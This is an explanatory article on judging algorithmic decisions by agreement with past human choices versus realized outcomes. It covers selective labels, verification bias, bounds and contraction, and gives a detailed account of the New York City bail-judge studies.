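# Judging AI decisions against past human choices or against realized outcomes

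## Two ways to score a decision and the problem of missing outcomes

Courts, lenders, hospitals and child welfare agencies use statistical models to make, or help make, decisions about individual people, such as which defendant to release before trial or which patient needs a heart test. In most of these settings, a person made the decision before the model was introduced, and developers use records of those past choices to build and check the model. Evaluators can use two obvious measures to judge whether the model decides well. The *agreement score* is the share of cases in which the AI makes the same choice as the human decision-maker. The *realized outcome* is what happened after the decision, such as a missed court date, a default or a heart attack.

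A model can score well against past human choices and badly against realized outcomes, or the reverse. Deciding which result to believe is hard because people usually see outcomes only for the cases that a human chose to release, fund or test.

### What each score measures

Agreement with past human choices is easy to compute. A court records a bail decision for every defendant on the day the judge makes it, so the data are complete and available immediately. A stronger reason to take human choices seriously is that the human may have had *private information*, meaning facts that the decision-maker saw but the data don't record, such as a relative waiting in the courtroom or a patient's grey face. Past choices partly reflect those facts, so a model that disagrees with an experienced doctor may be missing something the doctor knew.

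The agreement score counts every departure from the human's choice as an error, even when the human was wrong. If a judge gets one case in five wrong, a flawless model would score 80%, while a model that copied every decision, including the mistakes, would score 100%. The score also depends on whose choices are used. Helzner (2026) faced this problem in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, a study of how language models sort insurance claims. No ready-made answer key existed, and creating one would have meant paying experts whose judgments vary.

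Outcomes show more directly than past human choices whether a decision served its purpose. Pretrial detention is meant for defendants who are likely to miss court or commit another crime, so evaluators can count how many released defendants did either. But outcomes depend partly on luck, and they can take a long time to appear. A borrower may take up to three years to default on a three-year loan. Often evaluators can't observe the outcome that matters, so they use a *proxy outcome*, a recorded event that stands in for it, such as re-arrest in place of crime.

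Developers choose between decisions and outcomes twice, once when they pick what a model learns to predict and again when they pick what to compare its output with in validation. The two choices need not match. A model trained on bail decisions estimates the probability that a judge would release someone with given recorded facts. It might even do better than the judge on outcomes, because a judge's inconsistency averages out over thousands of files, although errors that judges make regularly do not. If judges detain people from one neighborhood for no good reason, the model will reproduce the pattern, and comparing it with further decisions by the same judges will make it look better for doing so. Validation on outcomes could in principle expose the error.

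Training a model on past decisions is a legitimate way to study the people who made them. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues modeled judges' choices for this purpose in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017) and concluded that judges respond to noise as if it were signal.

### Selective labels

Let X stand for the recorded facts about a defendant, such as age, charge and earlier missed court dates. Let D = 1 if the judge releases the defendant and D = 0 otherwise. Let Y be a *potential outcome*, which is what would happen to a person under a given decision, whether or not anyone made that decision. Here Y = 1 if the defendant would miss court after release, and Y = 0 if the defendant would appear. A detained defendant cannot skip the hearing, so the outcome under detention needs no estimating. The court's files contain X and D for every defendant, but Y only where D = 1.

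Data like these have *selective labels*: they record the outcome only for cases on which an earlier decision-maker took a particular action, such as releasing, lending or testing. "Label" is the machine-learning word for the answer that a model learns to predict. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, gave the problem its name and pointed out why it spoils ordinary testing. The cases with known outcomes are not a random sample, because they passed through a human filter. In symbols, the quantity of interest splits into a seen and an unseen part:

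P(Y=1 | X) = P(Y=1 | X, D=1) · P(D=1 | X) + P(Y=1 | X, D=0) · P(D=0 | X)

The files supply three of the four terms on the right-hand side. The missing term is P(Y=1 | X, D=0), the rate at which detained people would have missed court if released. Even ten times as many records of the same kind would not supply it.

Missing outcomes limit some comparisons more than others. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls consulting for a company that wanted to automate small loans. When the model would have rejected someone the loan officer approved, the repayment record showed whether the borrower defaulted as the model predicted. When the model would have approved someone the officer turned down, there was no loan and so no repayment record to check. An evaluation on the recorded cases can therefore show that a model catches bad risks the humans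 missed, but it is much less useful for judging whether the model would find good risks among the people they refused.

An outcome Y can be missing for two reasons, and *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) allows for both. The outcome may exist but be unobserved, as when a patient has a blocked artery that no one tested for. Or it may never have existed, as with default on a loan that no bank made. The difference matters in practice because only an outcome that exists can be observed later.

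Medical researchers have known this problem for decades as *verification bias*. They judge a cheap test by comparing it with a definitive one, but doctors tend to order the definitive test for patients who already look ill. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, a simulation study, uses the PSA blood test for prostate cancer as its example. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose PSA is above some threshold, such as 4 ng/ml, so little is known about how many men below it have cancer. In a 1983 *Biometrics* article, Begg and Greenes warned that leaving out the unverified patients can seriously bias estimates of a test's accuracy.

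When only patients with a positive result go on to the definitive test, the bias has a predictable direction. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that the initial test's sensitivity (the share of ill people it catches) comes out too high, because the ill people it missed are not counted. Its specificity (the share of healthy people it clears) comes out too low. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites one review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, in which 26% had verification bias that the researchers had not recognized, and another that found the bias in 54% of 112 studies.

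Some medical datasets hide missing outcomes by recording every untested patient as healthy, which *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) describes as a common practice. A patient is then labeled as sick only if they have the disease and were tested for it, so a model trained on these apparent outcomes is partly learning to predict whom doctors test. If doctors test women too rarely for heart disease, the data will understate heart disease in women, and a model may recommend fewer tests for them.

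### One hundred defendants

An invented example shows how much the two scores can differ. A judge sees 100 defendants and releases 70, of whom 7 miss court. A model run on the same 100 files also picks 70 people for release.

| | Model would release | Model would detain |
|---|---|---|
| Judge released | 60 people, 2 missed court | 10 people, 5 missed court |
| Judge detained | 10 people, outcome unseen | 20 people, outcome unseen |

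The judge and the model both release 60 of the 100 people and both detain 20, so their agreement score is 80%. Chance alone could produce much of that agreement, because two decision-makers who each released 70% of people at random, independently of each other, would agree 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

On outcomes, the judge's total is 7 missed court dates. The model's total is 2 plus u, where u is the number of missed dates among the 10 people whom the judge detained and the model would release. Since u could be anything from 0 to 10, the model's total lies between 2 and 12. The model does better than the judge if u is below 5, equally well if u is 5, and worse if u is above 5.

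Since the model and the judge release the same number of people, u also determines how many people the model detains needlessly. Each additional missed court date under the model means it has also jailed one more person who would have turned up. If u is 3, the model has two fewer missed court dates than the judge and needlessly detains two fewer people. If the model had released fewer people than the judge, it could have reduced missed court dates simply by detaining more people, and the comparison would need a way to weigh needless detentions against missed court dates.

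The agreement score doesn't help with any of this, because it is 80% whether u is 0 or 10. Looking only at the 20 disagreements doesn't help much either, because the outcome is known for only half of them. In that half, the model looks good because 5 of the 10 people it would have detained missed court, compared with 2 of the 60 whom both released.

An obvious next step is *imputation*, which means estimating a missing outcome from similar cases with known outcomes. Based on their recorded facts, the model rates the 10 people with missing outcomes as low-risk, much like the 60 people whom both it and the judge released. Of those 60, 2 missed court, a rate of 3.3%. Applying that rate to the 10 people adds about 0.3 missed court dates, for a model total of about 2.3. A more cautious analyst might use the 10% rate among everyone the judge released, which gives a total of 3. Under either estimate,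 the model does much better than the judge.

Private information could overturn that result. Suppose the judge detained these 10 people because each of them had talked in court about leaving the state, but the clerk didn't record it. The 60 released people with similar files said no such thing, so their good record is a poor guide to how the other 10 would have behaved. If 6 of the 10 would have left, the model's total is 8 and the judge was better. Suppose instead that the judge was reacting to scowls and scruffy clothes, which have no bearing on whether people come to court. Then the imputed figure is about right and the model is far better, but the recorded data are the same as in the first case.

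One might object that the unseen group would need a miss rate of 50% for the model merely to tie, which is fifteen times the rate among the 60. That is a fair point, and it does make the first story demanding. But selection by experts can produce gaps of that size. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, work out the mechanism for heart disease that does not show on an electrocardiogram (ECG), the tracing of the heart's electrical activity. Take patients whose tracings look normal, and suppose 5% have hidden disease. Suppose doctors, going by symptoms and blood results, send 90% of those patients for the definitive test and only 10% of the rest. By Bayes' rule, about 32% of the tested patients will have the disease, and about 0.6% of the untested. The tracings are the same, yet the rates differ by a factor of more than fifty. (The percentages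 here are for illustration; the formula is theirs.)

A model trained on the tested patients will learn that a normal tracing goes with high risk. Schubert and colleagues found signs of this in real emergency-department data. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. Three ECG models scored 0.740 to 0.770 among patients who had the invasive test, but only 0.381 to 0.478 among untested patients, which is worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

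The comparison is imperfect because the outcome changed along with the patients. In the tested group it was a stent or bypass operation within 10 days. In the untested group it was a death or other major cardiac event within 30 days, which can have causes other than a missed diagnosis. Still, the change of outcome does not readily explain a reversed ranking. Schubert and colleagues also trained models on forms of the disease that do show on an ECG, and these kept an AUROC of 0.680 to 0.709, while a model trained on unstable angina, which can leave the ECG normal, fell to 0.310. This pattern fits the selection explanation well.

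### What evaluators can do about it

Imputation assumes *selection on observables*, which means that cases with the same recorded facts have the same average outcome whichever way the human decided them. In other words, the human had no relevant information beyond the recorded facts. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) shows that if this assumption holds and every type of person has some chance of release, an analyst can estimate the trade-off between a model's accuracy and its fairness as if no outcomes were missing. Without the assumption, the data generally narrow the answer only to a range. Lenders use this kind of imputation to estimate how rejected applicants would have repaid, and call it reject inference.

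Begg and Greenes' correction for verification bias takes the illness rate among verified patients and applies it to everyone with the same test result. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients test positive and 900 test negative. Doctors verify 80 of the positives and find 40 ill, and verify 90 of the negatives and find 9 ill. Among verified patients, 40 of the 49 ill people tested positive, a sensitivity of 82%. Half of the verified positives and a tenth of the verified negatives were ill, so the correction estimates 50 ill people among all 100 positives and 90 among all 900 negatives. This lowers the sensitivity to 50 out of 140, or 36%.

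The arithmetic is sound if doctors chose whom to verify by the test result alone. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* reports that if doctors also used other patient information, even the share of positives who are truly ill is distorted. The correction is also unreliable in small samples, as the PSA simulation showed for tests that miss few ill people. In the example, each ill patient found among the verified negatives represents ten patients, so a couple of chance findings can change the answer a lot.

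Economists have tried to relax the assumption by modeling the selection itself. James Heckman's work in the 1970s is the classic example, and he received the 2000 Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences for methods of analyzing selective samples. The usual model has one equation for the outcome and another for whether the outcome is observed, and it allows the unrecorded influences in the two equations to be correlated. In bail decisions, a judge's unrecorded misgivings could then be correlated with a defendant's unrecorded risk. The analyst still has to assume something about the form of the equations or the distribution of those influences, often that it follows a bell curve. The missing outcomes are the data one would want for checking that assumption.

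Missing outcomes can also be handled with almost no assumptions. *Anatomy of the Selection Problem* (Manski, 1988; published as a journal article in 1989) proposed computing *bounds*, the lowest and highest values a quantity could take when some outcomes are unseen. For a yes-or-no outcome, setting every unseen case to 0 gives the lower bound, and setting every unseen case to 1 gives the upper bound. The distance between the bounds equals the share of cases that are unseen.

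Manski illustrated the problem with a survey of homeless people in Minneapolis. Interviewers spoke to 106 men in December 1985, but six months later they could find only 64, of whom 21 had a home. If none of the 42 missing men had found a home, the share with a home was 21 out of 106, or 20%. If all of them had, it was 63 out of 106, or 59%. Reporting only the rate among the men they found, 21 out of 64 or 33%, would hide how much the estimate depends on the missing men. For women, whom the interviewers lost track of more often, the bounds were 10% and 65%.

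In the bail example, the share of all 100 defendants who would miss court after release lies between 7% and 37%. Recording untested patients as healthy amounts to reporting the bottom of such a range as the true rate. The comparison between judge and model is less uncertain than the overall rate. Thirty outcomes are missing, but judge and model made the same choice in 20 of those cases, so those unknowns cancel. As D'Amour explains, the width of the bounds on such a comparison depends on the cases that the human refused and the AI would accept, of which there are 10 here. The bounds are therefore narrow if the model seldom overrules a refusal. If it would overrule many refusals, it may be much better or much worse than the judge, and worst-case bounds will often be too wide to show which.

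Differences in leniency between decision-makers can narrow the range. *Leniency* is the share of cases in which a decision-maker takes the action that reveals the outcome; for a judge, it is the release rate. Suppose a second judge in the same court sees 100 similar defendants and releases 90, of whom 12 miss court. Only 10 outcomes are missing, so if all 100 had been released, between 12% and 22% would have missed court. This range applies to the first judge's defendants only if the two groups are alike. Researchers therefore look for *quasi-random assignment*, an arrangement such as a court rota that gives different decision-makers similar cases without a deliberate lottery. Lakkaraju and colleagues used this idea to build a test called *contraction*, in which a model starts with the cases that the most lenient decision-makers released, where every outcome is known, and chooses which to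 remove.

Sometimes a substitute outcome is available for everyone, including people on whom the human did not act. Schubert and colleagues, for example, checked whether untested patients died or came back with a heart attack within a month. This works only where the condition exists whether or not anyone looks for it, and the substitute has the usual weaknesses of a proxy. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) suggests learning from the human decisions where experts are consistent and outcomes are missing. That seems reasonable when experts agree because they are right, but any error they share is built into what is learned.

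Randomizing gives the most trustworthy answer. Releasing detained defendants by lottery would reveal the missing outcomes, but few courts would agree to it outside borderline cases. A milder design leaves the decision with a human and randomizes whether they see the AI's advice. This measures how people decide with the tool, which may be very different from how the tool would decide alone. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) mentions a trial of software that recommended employment programs for jobseekers, in which the caseworkers largely ignored the recommendations. Even a trial that randomizes advice can only put bounds on how well the AI would do alone, because the AI would accept some people whom every human in the trial refused, and their outcomes remain unknown.

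### Good decisions with bad outcomes

Even if every outcome were known, it would be a mistake to grade each decision by how it turned out. A judge who releases someone with a 3% chance of missing court has probably decided well, even though about 3 in 100 such people will not appear. Helzner argues more generally that an outcome depends on how uncertain events turn out, which the decision-maker can't control. Outcomes therefore measure decision quality directly only under strong assumptions, including that the decision-maker had enough information to learn the true probabilities and had the right incentives.

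Realized outcomes are a poor way to judge a single choice but a reasonable way to judge a policy over many cases, because luck matters less as cases accumulate. If each of the judge's 70 released defendants had a 10% chance of missing court, the expected number of missed dates would be 7, but anything from 2 to 12 would be unremarkable. A total of 5 under a model would not show that the model was better. With 7,000 released defendants, the expected number is 700 and the ordinary range is roughly 650 to 750, so a total of 500 would almost certainly show that the model was better.

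More cases do not remove every bias. A judge who works the night shift may see riskier defendants than a colleague does, and will keep looking worse no matter how many cases are included. The measured outcome may also leave out goals the human pursued, which are called *omitted payoffs*. A judge may have released a defendant despite a substantial risk of missing court because jail would have made the defendant lose a job or left a child without a parent. If the score is based only on missed court dates, such a release will always count as a mistake, and more data will only increase the statistical confidence in that result.

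## New York City bail judges compared with a risk model

Kleinberg and colleagues applied several of these methods to bail decisions in New York City, in a study circulated in 2017 and published in 2018. They began with records of all 1,460,462 arrests in the city between November 2008 and November 2013. Many of these cases never reached a release decision, usually because the police had issued a ticket or the court had disposed of the case at the first hearing. That left 758,027 cases. The researchers set aside 203,338 of them for a final check and worked with the other 554,689. Judges released 73.6% of the defendants in this working set, and 15.2% of those released missed a court date.

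New York is one of a handful of states that ask judges to consider only whether a defendant will come back to court, not whether the defendant is dangerous. A missed court date, or "failure to appear", is therefore close to what the law tells judges to predict. Kleinberg and colleagues use "crime" as shorthand for it, so their main finding that a model could cut crime by about a quarter refers, in New York, to missed court dates.

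The model consists of gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree sorts defendants by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether they have missed court before, and gives the same predicted risk to everyone who ends up in the same group. Boosting builds many small trees in sequence, fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds the results. The inputs were the current charge, the criminal record (including earlier missed court dates) and age, but not race or ethnicity. The model could learn only from defendants whom judges had released.

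The judges had more information than the model. They saw the defendant in person and received a recommendation from a local nonprofit, based on a six-item checklist that included whether the defendant had a phone and an address in the city. The study therefore compares the model with judges who already had a simple risk tool.

The model had an AUROC of 0.707 among released defendants in the test data. Kleinberg and colleagues explain that this figure doesn't show whether the model would make better decisions than a judge, because that also depends on how well judges already rank defendants. Even a very accurate model would add nothing if judges ranked defendants perfectly, while a weak model could help a great deal if they released people at random.

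### The riskiest one percent

Some of the evidence requires no guesses about missing outcomes. The researchers ranked 110,938 test cases by predicted risk. Judges had released 48.5% of the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released missed court. At the low-risk end, where most defendants are, judges released more than 90%. So judges did respond to risk, but they released many people with very high predicted risk.

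The model gave these defendants an average predicted risk of 62.6%. They missed court slightly less often than that, but still at nearly four times the average rate for released defendants. If they had something reassuring about them that the files left out, they should have turned out much safer than predicted. Over the rest of the risk range, predictions and outcomes matched almost exactly.

The choice of model matters most for the riskiest cases. Kleinberg and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to the same data, and only 30.6% of the cases in its riskiest 1% were also in the boosted trees' riskiest 1%. Of the people flagged only by the trees, 54.4% missed court, compared with 40.0% of those flagged only by the regression.

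This does not prove that the judges made a mistake. A judge may think jail is so harmful that even a 56% chance of a missed court date does not justify it. But that judge should then jail only people with an even higher risk. Checking this requires looking at the people judges jailed, and nobody could observe whether they would have missed court if released.

### Contraction

Contraction depends on lenient and strict judges seeing similar defendants. New York does not assign cases to judges at random, but a Brooklyn courthouse's caseload on one Monday in February 2009 looks much like its caseload on another Monday that month. Kleinberg and colleagues grouped cases by borough, courthouse, year, month and day of the week, and kept the 577 groups with at least five judges. These groups contained 56.5% of the cases.

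They checked whether assignment was as good as random within a group by predicting each defendant's risk from the recorded facts and testing whether it varied with the judge's leniency. They then shuffled the leniency labels 1,000 times to see how much variation chance alone would produce. The real data looked no different from the shuffled data. This supports random assignment as far as the recorded facts go, but it can't rule out differences in facts that nobody recorded.

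Within each group, the researchers sorted the cases into fifths by how lenient the judge was. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants, the next fifth released 76.3%, and the strictest fifth released 60.6%. Since the judges' caseloads were alike, out of every 100 defendants the second fifth jailed about 6.6 whom the most lenient fifth would have released.

The researchers next compare the model with the second most lenient fifth of judges. They start with everyone the most lenient fifth released and remove people in order of predicted risk, highest first, until 76.3% of the original caseload remains free, the same share that the second fifth released. They then compare the number of missed court dates among those who remain with the number for the second fifth, whose defendants were similar. Every outcome is known because judges had released everyone in the starting group.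 To compare the model with stricter judges, the researchers keep removing people until the release rate matches theirs.

The second most lenient fifth of judges jailed a further 6.6% of defendants compared with the most lenient fifth. They could have drawn all of these extra detentions from the 12.0% of defendants with the highest predicted risk, because the most lenient judges had jailed only nearly half of that group. Only 33.2% of the extra detentions came from there. The other two-thirds were of defendants with lower predicted risk, while riskier defendants were released. The stricter fifths showed much the same pattern.

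The outcomes suggest that the model ranked defendants by risk better than the judges did. Compared with the most lenient fifth of judges, the second most lenient fifth reduced missed court dates by 9.9%. If the model had chosen the same number of extra people to jail, the reduction would have been 20.1%. It could have matched the judges' 9.9% by jailing 2.8 extra people per 100 instead of 6.6. Averaged over the four stricter groups, the model needed only 48.2% as many extra detentions to achieve the same reductions as the judges. The judges still did better than they would have by choosing the extra people at random.

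The same removal of high-risk people can also simulate a warning system that alerts judges when they are about to release someone above a set risk level. Jailing one more defendant in every 100 this way would cut missed court dates by nearly 5%. Like all the study's policy estimates, this one assumes that judges would follow the model every time. Only a trial could show how they would respond.

Contraction can't test any release rate above that of the most lenient judges, here 82.9%, because nobody knows how the defendants those judges detained would have behaved if released.

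The other limit is that judges may see danger signs that aren't in the files. The people who remain free at the end are those whom both a lenient judge and the model would release. If lenient judges are unusually good at spotting these signs, they will have detained the people with hidden risks before the model makes its selection. Some of the model's apparent success would then be due to the judges, and a model working alone could not repeat it.

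Kleinberg and colleagues tested whether lenient judges were better at screening out hidden risks. They trained a new model only on defendants released by the most lenient fifth of judges and used it to predict outcomes for defendants released by stricter judges. If the lenient judges had been better at screening, these predictions would have been too low. The predictions were about right for all four stricter groups and across the full range of risk.

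The same judge may release more people in some courthouses or months than in others, and the researchers also used this variation. After accounting for predicted risk, they detected no difference in the rate of missed court dates among the people released when a judge was more lenient than usual. The estimated effect was 0.012, with a standard error of 0.012.

These checks are persuasive but not conclusive. Stricter judges release fewer people, so if they use private information well, the people they release should be safer than their files suggest. If stricter judges were also less skilled than lenient ones, this effect could hide it. To explain the results, however, the two effects would have to cancel out at four different levels of strictness, which seems unlikely.

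### Re-ranking everyone

Contraction can't show whom a city could safely release to reduce its jail population, so Kleinberg and colleagues simulated a policy they call re-ranking. The model ranks all defendants by predicted risk, including those whom judges jailed, and releases them starting with the lowest risk until it reaches a chosen release rate.

The researchers used the recorded outcome for defendants released by both the model and the judge, and imputed the outcome for those the model released but the judge jailed. They used 40% of the data to train the ranking model, 40% for imputation and 20% for testing.

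Under the judges' decisions, 11.3% of all defendants, including those jailed, missed court. Counting all defendants makes the figure comparable across release rates. At the same release rate, the model's estimated figure was 8.5%, a reduction of 24.7%. If the city used the model to keep missed court dates at the judges' level, it could jail about 15% of defendants instead of 26%, a reduction of 42.0%. Kleinberg and colleagues also compared the model with each of the 25 judges who had the most cases, and it did better than all of them.

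These estimates assume selection on observables, so they could be wrong if judges use information that isn't in the files. The researchers give the example of a gang tattoo that judges see but the files don't mention. If judges never release young people with such tattoos, imputation will give those jailed defendants the good record of released young people without tattoos.

The result does not seem to depend entirely on imputation. When the model re-ranks defendants at a constant release rate, each swap jails someone the judge released and releases someone the judge jailed. The researchers measured the benefit of each half separately. Most of it came from jailing high-risk people whom judges had released, and their outcomes are on record. The 42.0% reduction in jailing depends more on imputation because it comes from releasing more people than the judges did.

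The researchers also calculated how the gains would change if the jailed defendants were riskier than their files suggest. Suppose the most lenient judges released 85 of every 100 people at some level of predicted risk. Their outcomes are known and match the predictions, so the researchers use the imputed rate for up to 85 people in every 100, but there is no such evidence for the other 15. If their true risk were three times the predicted risk (capped at 100%), the reduction in missed court dates would fall from 24.7% to 18.4%.

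Kleinberg and colleagues report that in the worst case, where all of the remaining 15 would have missed court, the model would still reduce missed court dates by 14.4% or the number of people in jail by 18.5%. These are 58.3% and 44.2% of its original reductions.

However, the working paper's table is inconsistent: the underlying rates it lists imply smaller worst-case gains than the percentages it reports. A missed-court rate of 10.49% is only about 7.5% below the judges' 11.34%, and a jail rate of 23.4% is only about 11% below theirs. The model does better than the judges on either set of figures, but the size of its advantage is less certain than the reported percentages suggest.

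Even this worst case is milder than Manski's bounds, which would treat every jailed defendant's outcome as unknown. It still assumes that the most lenient judges' defendants are a fair guide to other judges' defendants, which is reasonable given the results of the contraction checks.

The researchers found smaller gains when they repeated the exercise with national data on 151,461 felony defendants from 40 large urban counties between 1990 and 2009. They counted either a missed court date or a re-arrest as a failure. They estimated that using the model would reduce failures by 18.8% at the same release rate, or jail 24.5% fewer people at the same failure rate. These data don't identify the judges, so the researchers couldn't use contraction and had to rely more on imputation.

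### A model trained to copy the judges

Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behavior, without using data on whether anyone missed court. They then used it in the contraction test, removing people from the released group in order of how likely the model predicted judges were to jail them. The table shows how far missed court dates fell, compared with the most lenient fifth of judges, for each way of choosing the extra people to jail.

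| Judges, by leniency | Share released | Judges' own choices | Model of defendants' risk | Model of judges' decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second fifth | 76.3% | 9.9% | 20.1% | 13.4% |
| Third fifth | 73.3% | 13.7% | 26.9% | 18.8% |
| Fourth fifth | 69.4% | 20.6% | 34.9% | 25.4% |
| Strictest fifth | 60.6% | 30.7% | 49.8% | 39.9% |

The model trained to copy the judges' decisions outperformed the judges at every level of strictness, and it achieved between a third and a half of the risk model's extra reduction. This may be partly because it pooled the opinions of many judges, and an average of many opinions tends to be better than a single one. To test this, the researchers trained a separate model on the decisions of each of seven judges with large caseloads. Each model also did better than the judges' actual decisions.

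Models trained to copy the judges could beat them because the judges' inconsistency averages out. Suppose 100 defendants have identical files, and judges jail 30 of them for reasons unrelated to risk, such as a bad mood or a defendant's failure to make eye contact. A model that uses only the files gives all 100 the same score, which removes these arbitrary differences in treatment.

*Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2021) describes research finding that Louisiana judges gave sentences about 6% longer after upset losses by the state university's football team. A model trained on those sentences without the football results would blend the harsher sentences with the ordinary ones. It would make the same recommendation for two defendants with the same file, but both might get a slightly longer sentence than if the team had never lost.

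Averaging does not remove the errors that judges share. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that judges give too little weight to important recorded facts such as earlier convictions. A model of their decisions will do the same, which helps explain why it did worse than the model of defendants' risk. Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, similarly concludes from a formal model of learning in résumé screening that algorithms trained on human decisions can remove human biases only if those decisions are noisy enough. Otherwise, the algorithms preserve the biases or make them worse.

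Averaging also discards any useful private information. If judges were responding to real warning signs in the courtroom, a model without access to those signs should have done worse than they did. It did better, so whatever the judges picked up outside the files seems to have hurt their decisions more than it helped on average, though an individual judge could be an exception.

The model trained to match judges' decisions prevented fewer missed court dates than the one trained on missed court dates. Ranking the models by agreement with judges would probably have put it first, because a model trained to match judges should agree with them more often.

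### What else the judges may have cared about

Kleinberg and colleagues chose bail partly to limit the problem of omitted payoffs, since the law defines bail's purpose narrowly. They say it would be foolish to draw the same conclusions about sentencing, where retribution, deterrence and remorse also matter.

Preventing violence is an obvious goal that the comparison might omit, since judges may worry about it whatever New York law tells them to consider. People likely to miss court were also more likely to be re-arrested. Of the released defendants in the riskiest 1% for missing court, 62.7% were re-arrested, compared with 25.9% of all released defendants. Ranking defendants by their risk of missing court would also reduce re-arrests for violent crime by an estimated 15.0%. A model trained on arrests for murder, rape and robbery would cut those arrests by an estimated 57.3%, but would reduce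 missed court dates by only 3.4%. A model can therefore do better than judges on both goals, but a city would still have to decide how much each one matters.

The basic model would hardly change the racial makeup of the jail population. Black and Hispanic defendants made up 88.9% of the people judges jailed and would make up 90.1% under the model, with a small rise in the Black share and a small fall in the Hispanic share. The researchers then ranked defendants separately within each group and capped the numbers of Black and Hispanic defendants jailed at the judges' levels. Missed court dates still fell by 24.6%, almost the same reduction as under the basic model. A stricter rule lowered the combined Black and Hispanic share to 80.4% and cut missed court dates by 22.7%. These results on who goes to jail leave open whether the recorded outcomes are themselves racially biased, and selection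 can complicate that problem, as Rambachan and Roth show in *Bias In, Bias Out* (2020).

Family circumstances and jobs are harder to account for because the data don't include them. In reply, Kleinberg and colleagues cite a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia in which half of 16 judges received bail guidelines based on statistical predictions. Their decisions matched the guidelines much more often than the other judges' decisions did. The researchers reason that judges who were already balancing risk against everything else they cared about would have had no reason to change.

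This is the weakest of their replies. Judges may follow official guidelines because their court has adopted them, or because doing so protects them if a release goes badly, so their compliance does not show that the guidelines served all their goals. The evidence from Philadelphia in 1981 also involves a different court and a different prediction method. The researchers call for more data on the question.

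Some practical objections have better answers. Judges might release risky people because the jail is full, but the results barely changed when the model had to match the city's actual release rate in every three-month period. Judges might also set bail that they wrongly believe a risky defendant can't pay. That mistake can't explain the cases where judges released people without requiring any money, and among the riskiest 1% of this group, 59.2% missed court.

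### Could any preferences explain the decisions?

Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, looks for decisions that no goals of a certain broad kind could justify, whatever private information the judge had. Checking possible goals one at a time can't establish this, because there is always another goal to check.

The test starts from a simple model of a judge. Let *a* be the harm from jailing someone who would have come to court, and *b* the harm from releasing someone who then misses court. If the judge thinks the chance of a missed date is *p*, the expected harm is *pb* from releasing the person and (1 − *p*)*a* from jailing them. The judge should therefore release the person whenever *p* is below *a*/(*a* + *b*). This threshold is 50% for a judge who considers the two errors equally bad, and higher for one who considers needless jailing worse.

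Researchers don't know a judge's risk threshold or what the judge saw in court. But if the judge predicts risk accurately, every group the judge releases should have an average risk no higher than the threshold, and every group the judge jails should have an average risk no lower than it. Suppose that 50% of the defendants with long records whom a judge releases miss court, and that at most 30% of the defendants with short records whom the judge jails would have missed it. The releases imply a threshold of at least 50%, and the detentions imply one of at most 30%. No single threshold fits both, even if the judge had information that the researchers lack.

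We can't observe whether jailed defendants would have missed court, so Rambachan uses the more lenient judges to put an upper bound on how many would have. For example, if the most lenient judges release 95 of 100 defendants with short records and 5 of those released miss court, then at most 10 of the 100 would miss court if all were released, because only 5 were jailed. If the judge under examination released 80 of 100 similar defendants and 4 missed court, then at most 6 of the 20 this judge jailed would have missed it, which gives the 30% in the example above.

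The argument fails if the threshold can differ for every kind of defendant. A judge who thinks jail is worse for people with long records could have a 50% threshold for them and a 30% threshold for others. Rambachan proves that any pattern of decisions can be explained if preferences may depend on every recorded fact. The same is true if the missing outcomes may take any value. The test therefore needs an *exclusion restriction*, an assumption that some recorded facts affect the judge's estimate of risk but not how much the judge minds each kind of error. The test compares only defendants who are alike in the facts that may affect preferences.

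Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, tested the decisions of the 25 judges with the largest caseloads, who heard 243,118 of the cases in their sample. In different versions of the test, the judges' preferences could depend on none of the recorded facts, on race, on race and age, or on race and whether the charge was a felony. At least five of the 25 judges (20%) made decisions that no combination of permitted preferences and private information could justify, because they distinguished too little between people at low and high risk.

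Twenty percent is a minimum, because the test gives judges the benefit of every doubt about what they knew, and a judge who passes it may still be making many mistakes. The figure does not support the stronger claim that most New York judges predict badly. Rambachan points out that the comparison by Kleinberg and colleagues, which pools the decisions of many judges, needs more assumptions to count as evidence of prediction mistakes. It must assume that all the judges have the same preferences and private information, and that their preferences don't vary with the defendant's characteristics. The newer test examines each judge separately and drops those assumptions, but its conclusion is more limited.

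Family circumstances remain a problem, but a smaller one. Rambachan and Ludwig explain that an unrecorded fact would threaten their result only if it shifted both a defendant's risk and the harm of jail in the same direction. Single parenthood might qualify, since a parent without childcare may find it harder to get to court and may suffer more from detention. Other facts that make jail more harmful, such as having a steady job, probably make people more likely to appear in court, so they can't explain why a judge released someone at high risk.

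Rambachan also estimated what would happen if a statistical rule replaced the judges who failed the test. The measure was a weighted average of missed court dates and detentions, calculated under the worst-case assumption about missing outcomes. Letting the rule decide only the cases at the extremes of predicted risk, where the mistakes occurred, was never worse than leaving them to the judge, and it improved the measure by up to 20%. Letting the rule decide every case had mixed effects, and with some weights it made the measure up to 25% worse. This would make sense if judges know something useful about defendants in the middle of the risk range, but a worst-case estimate can't establish that they do.

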